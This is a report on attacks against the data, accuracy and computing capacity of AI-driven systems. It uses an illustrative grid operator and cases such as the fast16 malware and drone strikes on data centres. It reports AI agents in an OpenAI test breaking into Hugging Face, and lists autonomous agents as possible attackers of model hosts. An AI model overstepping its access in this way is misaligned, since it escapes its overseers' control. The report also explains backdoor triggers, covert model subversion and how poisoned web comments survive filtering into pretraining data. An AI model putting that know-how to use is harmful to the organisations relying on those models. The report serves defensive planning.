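# Cyber attacks on the data, accuracy and computing capacity of AI-driven systems, and how to plan a defence

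## What AI-driven systems depend on and why that creates new targets

An AI-driven system is a service or machine whose decisions depend on the output of a trained model. A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to spot fraud, hospitals to estimate which patients will need to come back, and electricity companies to predict demand.

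AI-driven systems need sound data, accurate output and enough computing capacity to deliver it on time. An attacker can do harm by falsifying the data, causing the model to make errors or wasting its processor time. These attacks can leave the system running, so the people who rely on it may not notice them for a while. The attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can influence a system, therefore includes the sources of the data and the companies that supplied the model.

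### How far critical sectors rely on AI

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's digest, states that 86% of the 196 responding firms reported using AI, up from 75% in 2024. The rise is less certain than it looks because the respondents and the questions both changed between the two surveys, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes. The respondents also do not represent the whole sector. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey of early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI. Large firms adopt AI far more often than small ones, which probably accounts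 for much of the gap.

The US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Its definition of predictive AI covers statistical and machine-learning methods that classify people or give them a risk score, so it can include fairly simple tools.

In April 2026, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 US investor-owned electric utilities. All the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, such as predictive models, and 68% were piloting or deploying generative AI, which produces text or images. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

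All of these numbers measure how much firms use AI, which is a rough guide to how much they depend on it. Only 2% of respondents to the UK finance survey had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through software tools) with broad autonomy, so in most of these firms a person still decides whether to act on an agent's output. A defence plan has to establish which decisions would go wrong if a particular model did, and no survey covers this.

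### An electricity operator with three AI-driven systems

Take an invented company that runs a regional high-voltage grid. All figures for it, here and later, are illustrative. It has three AI-driven systems:

- A load-forecasting model predicts the next day's electricity demand, and the control room uses the prediction to decide which power stations to keep ready.
- A camera system inspects the lines. Drones photograph them, a model marks cracked insulators and overhanging branches, and repair crews go where the marks are.
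- A language-model assistant, which a vendor supplies, searches manuals and incident tickets and answers engineers' questions in plain language.

This company's use of AI is not unusual. *AI Breaks Out*, by the consultancy L.E.K., reports survey data in which 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand, and Deloitte's respondents put asset inspection among their most widely deployed uses. The assistant is based on a scenario in *SoK*, a review of AI risks in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in which a transmission operator consults a vendor's assistant about faults and maintenance.

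### From meter readings to a decision

The forecasting model is the simplest of the three to follow from end to end.

Data collection comes first. Meters report consumption, a weather service supplies temperatures, and engineers remove duplicates and fill gaps before storing the records.

Then comes training. Suppose the model has only two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and predicts evening demand as

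demand = *a* + *b* × *d*,

where *d* is the number of degrees by which the temperature falls below 15 °C. The records contain three evenings: 3,000 megawatts (MW) at *d* = 0, 3,250 MW at *d* = 5 and 3,500 MW at *d* = 10. A training program compares the model's output with these records, computes the error (engineers call it the loss) and adjusts *a* and *b* until the error stops shrinking. Here it arrives at *a* = 3,000 and *b* = 50. These numbers are the model's weights. A real forecasting model has many more of them and a large language model has billions, and the fit is never perfect, but the principle is the same. Engineers normally test the result on records that they kept out of training before they put it to work.

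The weights then go into a file on a server. Anyone who can write to that file can change the forecasts.

Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. The weather service predicts 7 °C for tomorrow evening, so *d* = 8 and the model returns 3,000 + 50 × 8 = 3,400 MW. The control room schedules that much generation plus a reserve, which is the decision all the earlier steps support.

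*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, divides this chain into a training stage and a deployment stage. Attackers can act in either one. The operator does not control the whole chain for its other two systems. For the cameras, it bought a pre-trained model, which a supplier had trained on a large collection of general photographs, and trained it further on its own pictures of insulators, a step called fine-tuning. The vendor did all the training for the assistant. The operator adds the retrieval store, the documents that the assistant searches before it answers. A false page in that store can change an answer the same day it is added, without any retraining.

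| System | Data | Accuracy | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecasting | Meter history, weather feed, calendar of holidays | Weights that match current demand; a true temperature on the day; comparison with actual demand afterwards | One server for a few minutes a day, a monthly retraining run, and a fixed deadline for the next day's schedule |
| Line-inspection cameras | The operator's labelled photographs; the supplier's pre-trained model and the images behind it; new drone pictures | Recognition of rare defects in any light; reports from crews who visit the site | Graphics processors for 40,000 pictures a week (illustrative); a backlog if each picture takes longer |
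| Manual and ticket assistant | The vendor's training data, out of the operator's sight; manuals, tickets and supplier notices in the retrieval store | Genuine, current documents; a vendor model that follows them; engineers who open the source page | The vendor's data centre, with a bill that grows with the amount of text; answers within seconds during an incident |

### Where the three targets sit among the usual security properties

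Information security classifies harm by the property an attacker violates. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means nobody has altered data, weights or results without authorisation. Availability means the system responds in time and at an acceptable cost.

Confidentiality matters less here than the other two, though it does matter as preparation, since an attacker who knows a model's weights can build stronger attacks against it. Data falls mostly under integrity and computing capacity under availability. Accuracy is harder to place, because it is a result: the other parts of the system produce it, and an attacker can spoil it through any of them. The operator's two-weight model makes this visible. Real demand tomorrow evening will be 3,400 MW, and four different faults give four different wrong forecasts (all figures illustrative):

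- Through the data: an attacker lowers the two cold-evening records to 3,200 and 3,400 MW. Retraining now gives *b* = 40, and the forecast is 3,320 MW.
- Through the input: a false weather feed gives 11 °C in place of 7 °C. The forecast is 3,200 MW.
- Through the weights: somebody changes 50 to 45 in the stored file. The forecast is 3,360 MW.
- Through the hardware: a faulty processor flips one binary digit while it multiplies 50 by 8, and 400 becomes 272. The forecast is 3,272 MW, and no error message appears. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

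Any of these numbers would look plausible for a winter evening. Comparing the forecast with metered demand the next day would reveal the shortfall but not its cause, and each cause needs a different repair: clean records and retraining, a trustworthy weather feed, a restored file, or a new processor. If the attacker still controls the meter records, the comparison would not reveal even the shortfall, because the false readings would match the false forecast, and the control room would learn of the shortage only from its effects on the grid.

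Published classifications place some attacks and effects under more than one heading. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) treats accuracy as a separate quality that suffers once integrity is lost, but also lists a continuing fall in accuracy under availability, because a service that is wrong too often has in effect stopped. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with timely and reliable access, and an integrity violation as interference that makes a system perform against its objectives and in line with the attacker's. They count poisoning, the planting or altering of training data, under both. For example, an operator loses availability if poisoned records make every forecast useless, but loses integrity if the forecast fails only on cold evenings, when a shortage does the most harm. They place attacks that increase energy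 use or delay under availability.

Damage can also spread from data to a model and back again. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, argue that data and models depend on each other so closely that a weakness in one compromises the other. For example, if an operator filled gaps in its meter history with its own forecasts, any errors in those forecasts would become training data for the next model.

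Banerjee and Aarne think the market already protects availability well, because an outage immediately costs a supplier revenue, while integrity gets too little attention. Their argument is convincing for outages, but less so for an attack that keeps the service running and makes it expensive, because the customer may simply pay the higher bill.

### Four reasons why reliance on a model creates new targets

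**A model's learned behaviour cannot be traced to a line of code.** In ordinary software, a reviewer can in principle find a harmful instruction because a programmer wrote it, but a trained model's behaviour is spread across weights that mean little individually. Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoned examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in it. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 policy study from the Belfer Center, argues that the weaknesses are inherent in the learning methods and so cannot be fixed like a bug.

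The contrast is fair for what a model learned in training, but much weaker for later changes to its weights. As Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, an attacker who sets weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and one who adds random noise causes a jump in the error that stands out against the developer's logs. A checksum, a short code that a program computes from a file, exposes a swapped model. A matching checksum proves only that the file is the one somebody approved, and it will still match if the training data was poisoned before approval.

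This comparison also overstates how thoroughly ordinary software is checked. Large programs contain far more code than anyone rereads, and most business software lacks the security proofs that parts of cryptography have. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the usual learning algorithms lack such proofs too, so their defences rest largely on what has worked in tests. They add that many AI systems face conventional attacks on the platforms beneath them. Stealing an administrator's password may well be the most direct way for an attacker to produce a false forecast.

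**Many users share the same upstream data and models.** Thapa and colleagues use the term AI supply chain for everything a system needs from others, including datasets, weights, software libraries, hardware and update channels. A compromise there can create common-mode exposure, the risk that many organisations fail together because they share one model, dataset or supplier. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 UK finance survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, and the three largest providers of model access accounted for 54% of reported provider relationships. Most US hospitals with predictive AI use models from their electronic health record vendor, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes*.

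Shared components are an old problem. A flaw in a popular software library also reaches thousands of companies at once, but a company can often read the correction to an open library and install it the same day. It has to wait for a vendor to correct a hosted model, and it cannot see what the vendor changed. Concentration has advantages, since a large supplier can pay for security staff that a regional grid company cannot, and one correction reaches every customer. The operator should still find out whether the neighbouring grid, whose help it expects in an emergency, bought the same camera model.

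**The amount of computation an answer takes can depend on the input.** A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the weights. As an illustration, if an assistant normally writes 300 tokens and a crafted request makes it write 12,000, the writing takes about forty times the work, even if each token takes the same amount. Work amplification is the ratio of the computation an attack causes to that of an ordinary request. A latency attack is an input or alteration that makes a model use far more time, energy or computation than normal. Vassilev and colleagues list the ability to submit queries as enough, so the sender does not need to break into anything.

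This does not hold for every model. The two-weight forecast takes one multiplication and one addition whatever the temperature. The problem is not unique to AI either. A badly built database search can occupy a server for hours, so administrators have long set time limits. Kato and colleagues name the equivalent precautions for AI, which are to limit tokens and control who may use the system. But a token limit can cause problems because the right answer is sometimes long, and an engineer dealing with a fault may need all of it.

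**A wrong answer often looks like a right one.** People expect ordinary software to crash or show an error message when it fails. In the scenario of Thapa and colleagues, an attacker tampers with a source that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is "unsafe but plausible". The person on duty, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it resembles correct procedure. Fluent text makes this worse because a false instruction has the same tone as a true one.

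This difference is also one of degree, since a spreadsheet with a wrong formula returns a tidy number too. How soon an error can be discovered matters more. The operator can check the forecast against actual demand within a day, provided that the meters report correctly. But a crew may not visit an insulator that the camera system passed as sound until it breaks, and nobody may ever compare the assistant's advice with the manual. The forecast is therefore the easiest of the operator's three systems to check, and the other two deserve more suspicion than their daily performance suggests.

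### Model sabotage and model subversion

Some attacks leave the model unchanged. In evasion, for example, an attacker slightly alters an input so that a sound model gives a wrong answer. Banerjee and Aarne discuss attacks that change the model itself and group them by the attacker's goal.

In model sabotage, an attacker makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation or "computationally inefficient". Inefficiency is easy to overlook. If sabotage doubles the processor time a camera model needs per picture but the model still finds every cracked insulator, its accuracy score will not show the damage.

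Model subversion makes a model serve an attacker's ends while it seems to work normally. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three forms. A systematic ideological bias affects answers everywhere and is the easiest to find, because testers only need to ask about political subjects repeatedly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A model with a secret loyalty would scheme for the attacker across many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne regard backdoors as already feasible and secret loyalties as beyond the models of their time, though they think this might soon change.

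The difference between sabotage and a backdoor matters most for testing. Suppose the operator tests the model on 500 photographs of cracked insulators, and the original model finds 475 of them (illustrative figures). A sabotaged version finds only 380, which is a clear drop. A version with a backdoor that makes it ignore cracks only when a strip of yellow tape hangs on the pylon also finds 475, because no test photograph contains the tape. Banerjee and Aarne accordingly call sabotage relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance. But this requires somebody to keep a trustworthy test set and run it after each update, and the operator would first have to write one for the assistant.

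Their paper concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, but the definitions fit a small forecasting model just as well. They consider sabotage by states unlikely at current capabilities, partly because AI is not yet essential to weapons development, and they expect it to become more likely as AI systems come to resemble critical infrastructure. This estimate may not apply to a grid operator, which is already critical infrastructure, because states have attacked such infrastructure before.

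## Whether attackers have shifted to these targets

States have attacked infrastructure before, but a planner cannot conclude from this that anyone is now targeting the data, accuracy or computing capacity of AI-driven systems. Discussions of the subject often fail to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that such attacks are possible, that someone has attempted them, and that attackers have changed their strategy to favour them.

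Banerjee and Aarne cite several studies in which researchers planted backdoors in language models through the training data, so there is little doubt that the attack is possible. But a researcher chooses the training data and knows that the model will learn from it. Somebody outside an AI company can only publish poisoned pages and hope that the company collects them and that its filters let them through, which Banerjee and Aarne call a "spray and pray" operation.

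Only a real case can show that somebody has attempted an attack. Accidental intrusions are also useful evidence, because they reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. Proving that attackers have changed strategy is harder, and would require counting attacks over several years and allowing for investigators looking harder than they used to. The count would still miss the most successful attacks, because their victims have not noticed them. One piece of sabotage software, for example, remained unexplained for about twenty years.

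### The fast16 sabotage software

*fast16* (2026), an analysis published in April by the security company SentinelOne, describes malware from 2005 that changed the results of engineering calculations and had nothing to do with AI. The malware's name first became public in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed programs that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on avoiding clashes with other countries' hacking operations. The entry for fast16 had the note "Nothing to see here – carry on".

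The journalist Kim Zetter reports in Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that in October 2017 somebody uploaded a copy of Fast16 to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, failed for years to decipher it, then used AI to establish its purpose. Even in 2026 only one antivirus engine classed the main file as malicious, with limited confidence.

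SentinelOne's account of how the software works comes down to five steps:

1. The installer looks for common security products and stops if it finds one, which keeps it off computers where somebody might notice it.
2. It copies itself to other Windows computers on the network through shared folders, relying on weak or default administrator passwords.
3. It installs a driver, a low-level component that Windows loads at start-up. The driver sits between the disk and the programs on it.
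4. When Windows reads a program from the disk, the driver compares the code with a set of 101 rules. If the code matches, the driver alters the copy in memory. The file on the disk stays as its maker supplied it, so comparing that file with the original on a clean machine would reveal nothing.
5. The altered program runs, and extra instructions scale some of its floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store values with a fractional part.

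An engineer who doubts a result will often rerun the calculation on another machine. SentinelOne points out that this check could have exposed the sabotage, but that spreading the driver across the network made this less likely, because the second machine would probably have the driver too and return the same wrong answer.

SentinelOne could not say for certain which programs the software altered. It compared the rules with a large collection of software from the period and named three candidates, including LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. In May 2026 a Symantec team that had earlier analysed Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, settled most of the question. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets. The tampering starts only when a simulation involves high explosives, so a car maker simulating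 crashes on an infected computer would have got correct results. For most of the tampering, the simulated material must also reach a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and, according to Symantec, can pass 30 only under the shock compression of a nuclear implosion device.

The size of the error grows with density. In one version for LS-DYNA, the reported pressure falls in a straight line from its true value at 30 g/cm³ to 1% of it at 60 g/cm³. For a density ρ between these points,

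share of true value = 1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30.

At 31 g/cm³ the program reports 96.7% of the true pressure, and at 33 g/cm³ about 90%. In one of the AUTODYN versions the reported pressure falls faster, to 73% of the true value at 33 g/cm³ and 10% at 40 g/cm³. Symantec found rules for up to ten builds of the two programs, which suggests that the operation lasted for years and kept up with the victims' software updates. The attackers apparently added rules for an older build after those for a newer one. The victims may have blamed the new version, gone back to the old one, and found that it gave wrong results too.

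### What is established about its author and target, and what is inferred

The technical purpose of fast16 is well established. SentinelOne and Symantec analysed the code separately. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examines the altered routine further and also treats physics simulations as the target. The date is fairly secure too, because the components have compiler timestamps from the summer of 2005. An author can forge timestamps, but the driver does not run on Windows 7 or later, which is consistent with that date.

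The density threshold is strong evidence that the victims were working on nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group that follows nuclear proliferation, adds in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* that commercial users of these programs do not commonly study metals anywhere near as dense.

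The evidence that the country was Iran is more indirect. David Albright, the institute's president, told Zetter that the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium all point to Iran, but that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications show that people in Iran used both programs at the time. However, a 2007 US intelligence assessment stated that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Israeli and German agencies believed the work resumed in 2005, and Albright thinks it continued on a smaller scale through computer simulation, which would have made simulation software an attractive target.

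Nobody has proved who wrote Fast16. The NSA list shows that the agency knew the name, and the list's relaxed advice suggests a friendly origin. Zetter Zero Day accordingly attributes the software to the United States, Israel or another ally. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) judges it almost certainly state-sponsored and "probably US in origin". SentinelOne describes it as state-grade work but names no country.

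The effect of the sabotage is unknown. SentinelOne thought that small, systematic errors could slow research or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Albright highly doubts that false figures reached real equipment. He believes that engineers saw too little pressure, concluded that their design had failed and wasted time improving it. In Symantec's test, however, lowering the pressure also made the simulated material compress more than it should have, so the engineers may have seen low pressure together with high density. Symantec notes that an expert might have spotted such inconsistencies. Albright estimates that a change of 1 to 5% would have escaped notice, but by the formula above, the change in the LS-DYNA version exceeds 5% at densities above about 31.5 g/cm³. The sabotage may therefore have been less subtle than the first reports suggested.

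The sources also disagree on how long before Stuxnet fast16 appeared. SentinelOne dates it at least five years before Stuxnet, and Symantec about two years before Stuxnet first became active. Zetter says the two date from the same period, because Stuxnet's developers were already registering its control domains in November 2005. If Zetter is right and the same governments were responsible for both, falsifying technical data was already part of a wider campaign twenty years ago.

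### Why software from 2005 is a precedent for AI

SentinelOne calls fast16 a harbinger of sabotage against very expensive computing workloads of national importance. Training a large model is such a workload, and it consists almost entirely of floating-point arithmetic that nobody can redo by hand and that costs a great deal to repeat. A state that once found it worthwhile to falsify explosives simulations might also find it worthwhile to falsify a rival's training run.

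The method would also work against a finished model. Suppose the electricity operator runs its load forecast on two servers as a precaution, but both have the same administrator password. Software of this kind, installed on both, takes 3% off any forecast above 3,300 megawatts (all figures are illustrative). On mild days both servers give the correct forecast. On a cold evening when the forecast should be 3,400 MW, both give 3,298 MW, and control room staff take the agreement as confirmation. The second server is a useful check only if an intruder on the first cannot reach it, which requires a separate network and separate passwords.

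Training is harder to falsify in this way than an explosives simulation, because a training program corrects its own errors. Suppose tampering makes every multiplication in the operator's two-weight model, demand = 3,000 + 50 × *d*, come out 3% too low. If this happens during both training and use, training settles on a weight of about 51.5 instead of 50, and the forecast for *d* = 8 is still 3,400 MW. If the tampering begins only after training, the forecast drops to 3,388 MW. An attacker would therefore need to distort the arithmetic when or where training cannot compensate, or by so much that someone would probably notice.

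The difficulty of such attacks also limits the threat. Fast16's developers had to understand specific builds of specific programs and the physics their users were studying. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that the expertise and effort were "massive". Symantec does not know whether a modern equivalent exists. Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks on training infrastructure outside their study, but consider it quite plausible that someone would plant bugs or inefficiencies there to slow a rival's AI development, especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

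### The argument that states will sabotage each other's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should expect such sabotage. They reason that a state that built and controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate all others, perhaps permanently, while a state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone. Rivals lose either way, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could do so through covert operations that degrade a training run, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. In the paper's account, no government dares to make an open bid for dominance, because every government can work this out.

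The authors call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. They cite a precedent for preventive action from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

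*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the dangers of a race to build AI that matches people at most tasks. The paper accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up, but argues that deterrence could become dangerously unstable. AI companies and governments can improve their defences, and better surveillance may make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects become very resistant to cyberattack, a rival can threaten only missile strikes. A government might hesitate to start a war over a training run, and if its opponent expects it to hesitate, the threat no longer deters.

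Secrecy also makes deterrence difficult, because deterrence works when the other side knows what will happen to it. Fast16 depended on its victims being unaware of it. A covert operation that slows a training run may gain time, but it gives no warning, and the developer may blame a software bug. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because a government could take an ordinary bug for sabotage and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem, listing setting escalation thresholds and surveilling rival projects among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution.

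The argument is about incentives to attack a handful of the most advanced projects. It gives governments and AI companies a reason to prepare for sabotage, but it has little bearing on a regional grid company's forecasting model. Such a company could still suffer if it rents computing capacity in a data centre that a state attacks.

### A model of AI capability as something to degrade

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) extends the list of targets beyond training runs. Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and describe how a country builds AI capability and how an adversary could reduce it.

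The model is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show which quantities raise or lower which others. It covers a single cabinet of AI chips, which needs electricity and cooling water, then a data centre that houses many cabinets, then national totals. When demand for a resource exceeds supply, the country invests in more, but the new supply arrives after a delay that varies by resource. A country with plenty of chips may therefore still be unable to run them for lack of power or water.

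An adversary can also target any of these resources. Clancy and Naugle list chips, electricity, water, datasets and skilled workers, and the means of attack range from cyber operations and economic pressure to drones. The model implies, though they do not say so, that an attacker gains most by hitting whichever resource is scarcest and slowest to replace. If the electricity operator supplies a large data centre, an adversary who wants to hold back the country's AI has a reason to attack the grid. That threat could matter more to the operator than anything in its own three AI-driven systems.

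Clancy and Naugle's model measures a nation's AI power partly by its total computing speed, and its sovereignty partly by the share of that speed it controls. Suppose a country has 10 units of computing speed and controls 6 of them, giving it a measured sovereignty of 0.6. If an attack destroys 2 of the foreign-controlled units, its total speed falls to 8 but its measured sovereignty rises to 6/8, or 0.75, so the share is misleading by itself. If an attacker poisons the country's models instead, neither number changes, because the chips run as fast as before. Clancy and Naugle leave poisoned datasets and compromised chip supplies to later versions, so their model covers attacks on computing capacity much better than attacks on data or accuracy.

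The model is also untested. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation, and they assume that AI will become an instrument of national power that states compete over. A planner can use the model to list what an adversary could attack, but it is not evidence that any adversary has chosen to attack those targets.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

When Clancy and Naugle began their work in January 2026, they regarded many of these risks as hypothetical. On 1 March, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS first said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at a site in the United Arab Emirates, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. By the evening of 2 March it had attributed the damage to drones. According to Fortune's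 *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), drones struck two sites in the Emirates directly, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby.

The strikes damaged buildings and cut power to equipment. Amazon warned that it expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the strikes disrupted services including banking, payments, food delivery and business software, and may have been the first to target data centres in a war.

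These events show that a state will attack large computing sites, but it is much less clear whether Iran did so because of AI. The same article reports that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on AWS, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The sites also handled ordinary commerce and were prominent American property within reach of Iranian drones, which may have been reason enough to attack them.

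The attacker's motive makes little difference to a defence plan. A bank that used one of these sites for fraud detection lost the service whether or not Iran intended to disrupt its model. A second site in the same region might not have been a reliable backup, since the drones reached two countries.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a major host of models and datasets. Hugging Face reported finding no tampering. The agents were part of a test, so there was no hostile attacker behind the break-in. But many organisations get their models from Hugging Face, so a compromise there could expose many of them at once.

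The absence of tampering is good news, but how far a customer can rely on it depends on the customer's own records. Suppose the operator's camera model started from a file on such a host. If the operator recorded the file's checksum before July, it can confirm that the file it uses now hasn't changed since. Otherwise, it has to trust the host's investigation.

### Reasons to doubt that strategy has shifted

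Banerjee and Aarne thought sabotage by states was unlikely when they wrote, because AI played a limited role in weapons development and the United States and China were not in an urgent race to build human-level AI. They still rank states as the actors most likely to attack the integrity of AI, because such attacks also include subversion, and a state may gain more from an AI system that spies for it than from one that no longer works. But states risk diplomatic damage and retaliation if the victim identifies them, and they may not want to use up a secret software flaw on a minor target.

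Neither reason will hold indefinitely, as Banerjee and Aarne recognise. Their figures already showed rapid military adoption, with the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rising from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. The Gulf strikes show that at least one state is willing to attack computing sites in wartime. But drone strikes are a poor test of an estimate about covert tampering with models. That estimate may be out of date, but none of these events has disproved it.

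They argue that corrupting a model earns criminals little compared with stealing its weights, stealing other data or locking a company's files for ransom. They consider one possible exception, in which an attacker buys certain shares and then biases investment funds' models to be too optimistic about them. They doubt that this would be profitable, because nobody can predict how far the models influence actual trades, regulators watch for unusual activity and the timing is difficult.

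The electricity market offers a similar opportunity. A trader who knew that the operator's forecast for a cold evening was 80 MW too low, as in the earlier example of falsified meter records, could buy power early and sell it during the shortage. The trader would face the same obstacles but would need to influence only one forecast. The profit argument is also weaker for computing capacity than for accuracy, since criminals can sell stolen processor time or demand money to stop an attack that runs up the victim's bill.

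*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) raises a different doubt, that real attackers rarely use machine-learning techniques. The incidents above support this. Fast16 spread through weak passwords, and Iran used drones. Even the claimed poisoning of the language model DeepSeek R1, which Banerjee and Aarne report, consisted of placing text in public code repositories. But the argument is about attackers' methods, and ordinary methods can also be used against AI-driven systems. An attacker with a stolen password could change 50 to 45 in the operator's weights file, for instance, without using machine learning. The argument is a reason to secure passwords, servers and suppliers before buying protection against sophisticated mathematical attacks, but not a reason to leave AI-driven systems out of the plan.

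There is strong evidence that these attacks are possible, but evidence of attempts is patchy, and a general change of strategy remains unproven. Fast16 even counts against a recent shift, because attackers were already using it to falsify computations in 2005. More decisions depend on computation now than did then, so the same strategy has more targets. An organisation can act on that growth without proof that attackers have changed strategy.

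### Which actors would attack what

The likely targets in the table are mostly inferred from what each actor wants and can reach. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to attack the integrity of AI. They do not discuss activists as a group, so the activist row is based on what they write about other attackers with small budgets and limited skills.

| Actor | Motive | Access | Most likely target | Evidence |
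|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Slowing a rival's research or weapons work; military advantage; pressure in wartime | Network intrusion, secret software flaws, recruited employees, drones and missiles | Research computing, military AI, large data centres and their power supply | Fast16, with its author inferred; the Gulf strikes |
| Insiders | Recruitment by a foreign service, ideology, a personal grievance | Legitimate access to training data, weights and logs; senior staff may be able to override controls | Fine-tuning data and stored weights | Banerjee and Aarne argue from access and knowledge of monitoring gaps |
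| Criminals | Money | Stolen passwords, rented tools, the public interface of a service | Files and services whose owner will pay to get them back; weights and processor time they can sell | The profit argument makes quiet corruption of a model less likely, with market manipulation as a possible exception |
| Activists | Publicity, protest against a company or policy | Public web pages, open datasets, public chat services | Public-facing assistants and the open data behind them | Inference only; the closest comparison is the crude poisoning of public datasets that Banerjee and Aarne expect from terrorist groups |
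| Autonomous agents | A goal that a developer set in a test, or one that the agent acquired in training and the developer did not intend | The tools, passwords and network connections that the developer allows, plus any flaw the agent finds | Hosts of models and datasets; in future, possibly the training of a successor model | The Hugging Face break-in, with no tampering found |

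## Protecting training data from poisoning

An attacker who cannot get into an organisation's servers may still be able to add data that its models will learn from. The electricity operator is exposed to this through the data it collects and through the models it buys, because their suppliers trained them on text and pictures from the public web.

The web data goes into pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a language model processes billions of tokens and learns to predict the next one. Post-training then uses much smaller datasets to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do a particular job. Far fewer people can write to these datasets than to the web, but an attacker who can does not have to hope that a developer will collect the poisoned data. For example, a contractor who labels the operator's photographs knows that the camera model will train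 on them.

### How a planted comment gets into a training set

Public comment sections are one way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, inserted comments into stored copies of web pages and followed them through the steps that turn such pages into training data:

1. The attacker posts text on somebody else's page. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many AI developers use, 3.4% had comments.
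2. A program extracts the text of the page and drops menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. Filters discard pages that are too short or repetitive, then pages that are not in English, then pages of low quality. The shares that passed were 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1%, so about 5.5% passed all three.
4. A deduplication program removes repeated pages. It made no difference to the planted comments.
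5. The developer trains the model on whatever is left.

Multiplying the shares gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13% of all pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. But an attacker would skip pages without a comment section, and would then need only about 6,300 posts, provided that the sites publish them and the crawler revisits the pages.

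Both figures are probably too low. Many sites block automated posting, which Graf and colleagues could not see from stored pages, and they tested only one developer's openly published filters. They also found that text in online advertisements hardly ever gets through, because the page text that crawlers save does not include it.

In the last step, training adjusts the model's weights to make each next token in a document more probable, so a planted document shifts the model towards its content as any other document does.

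### Worse in general, or wrong only on cue

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes poisoning that degrades overall performance, for example through false labels, from backdoors that leave accuracy on clean inputs intact. Suppose the operator fine-tunes its camera model on 8,000 labelled photographs (illustrative figures). If a contractor labels 800 cracked insulators as sound, the model will miss cracks in all kinds of photographs, and a correctly labelled test set will reveal the problem. To plant the yellow-tape backdoor from the earlier example, the contractor would instead add perhaps 40 pictures of cracked insulators with yellow tape on the pylon and label them as sound.

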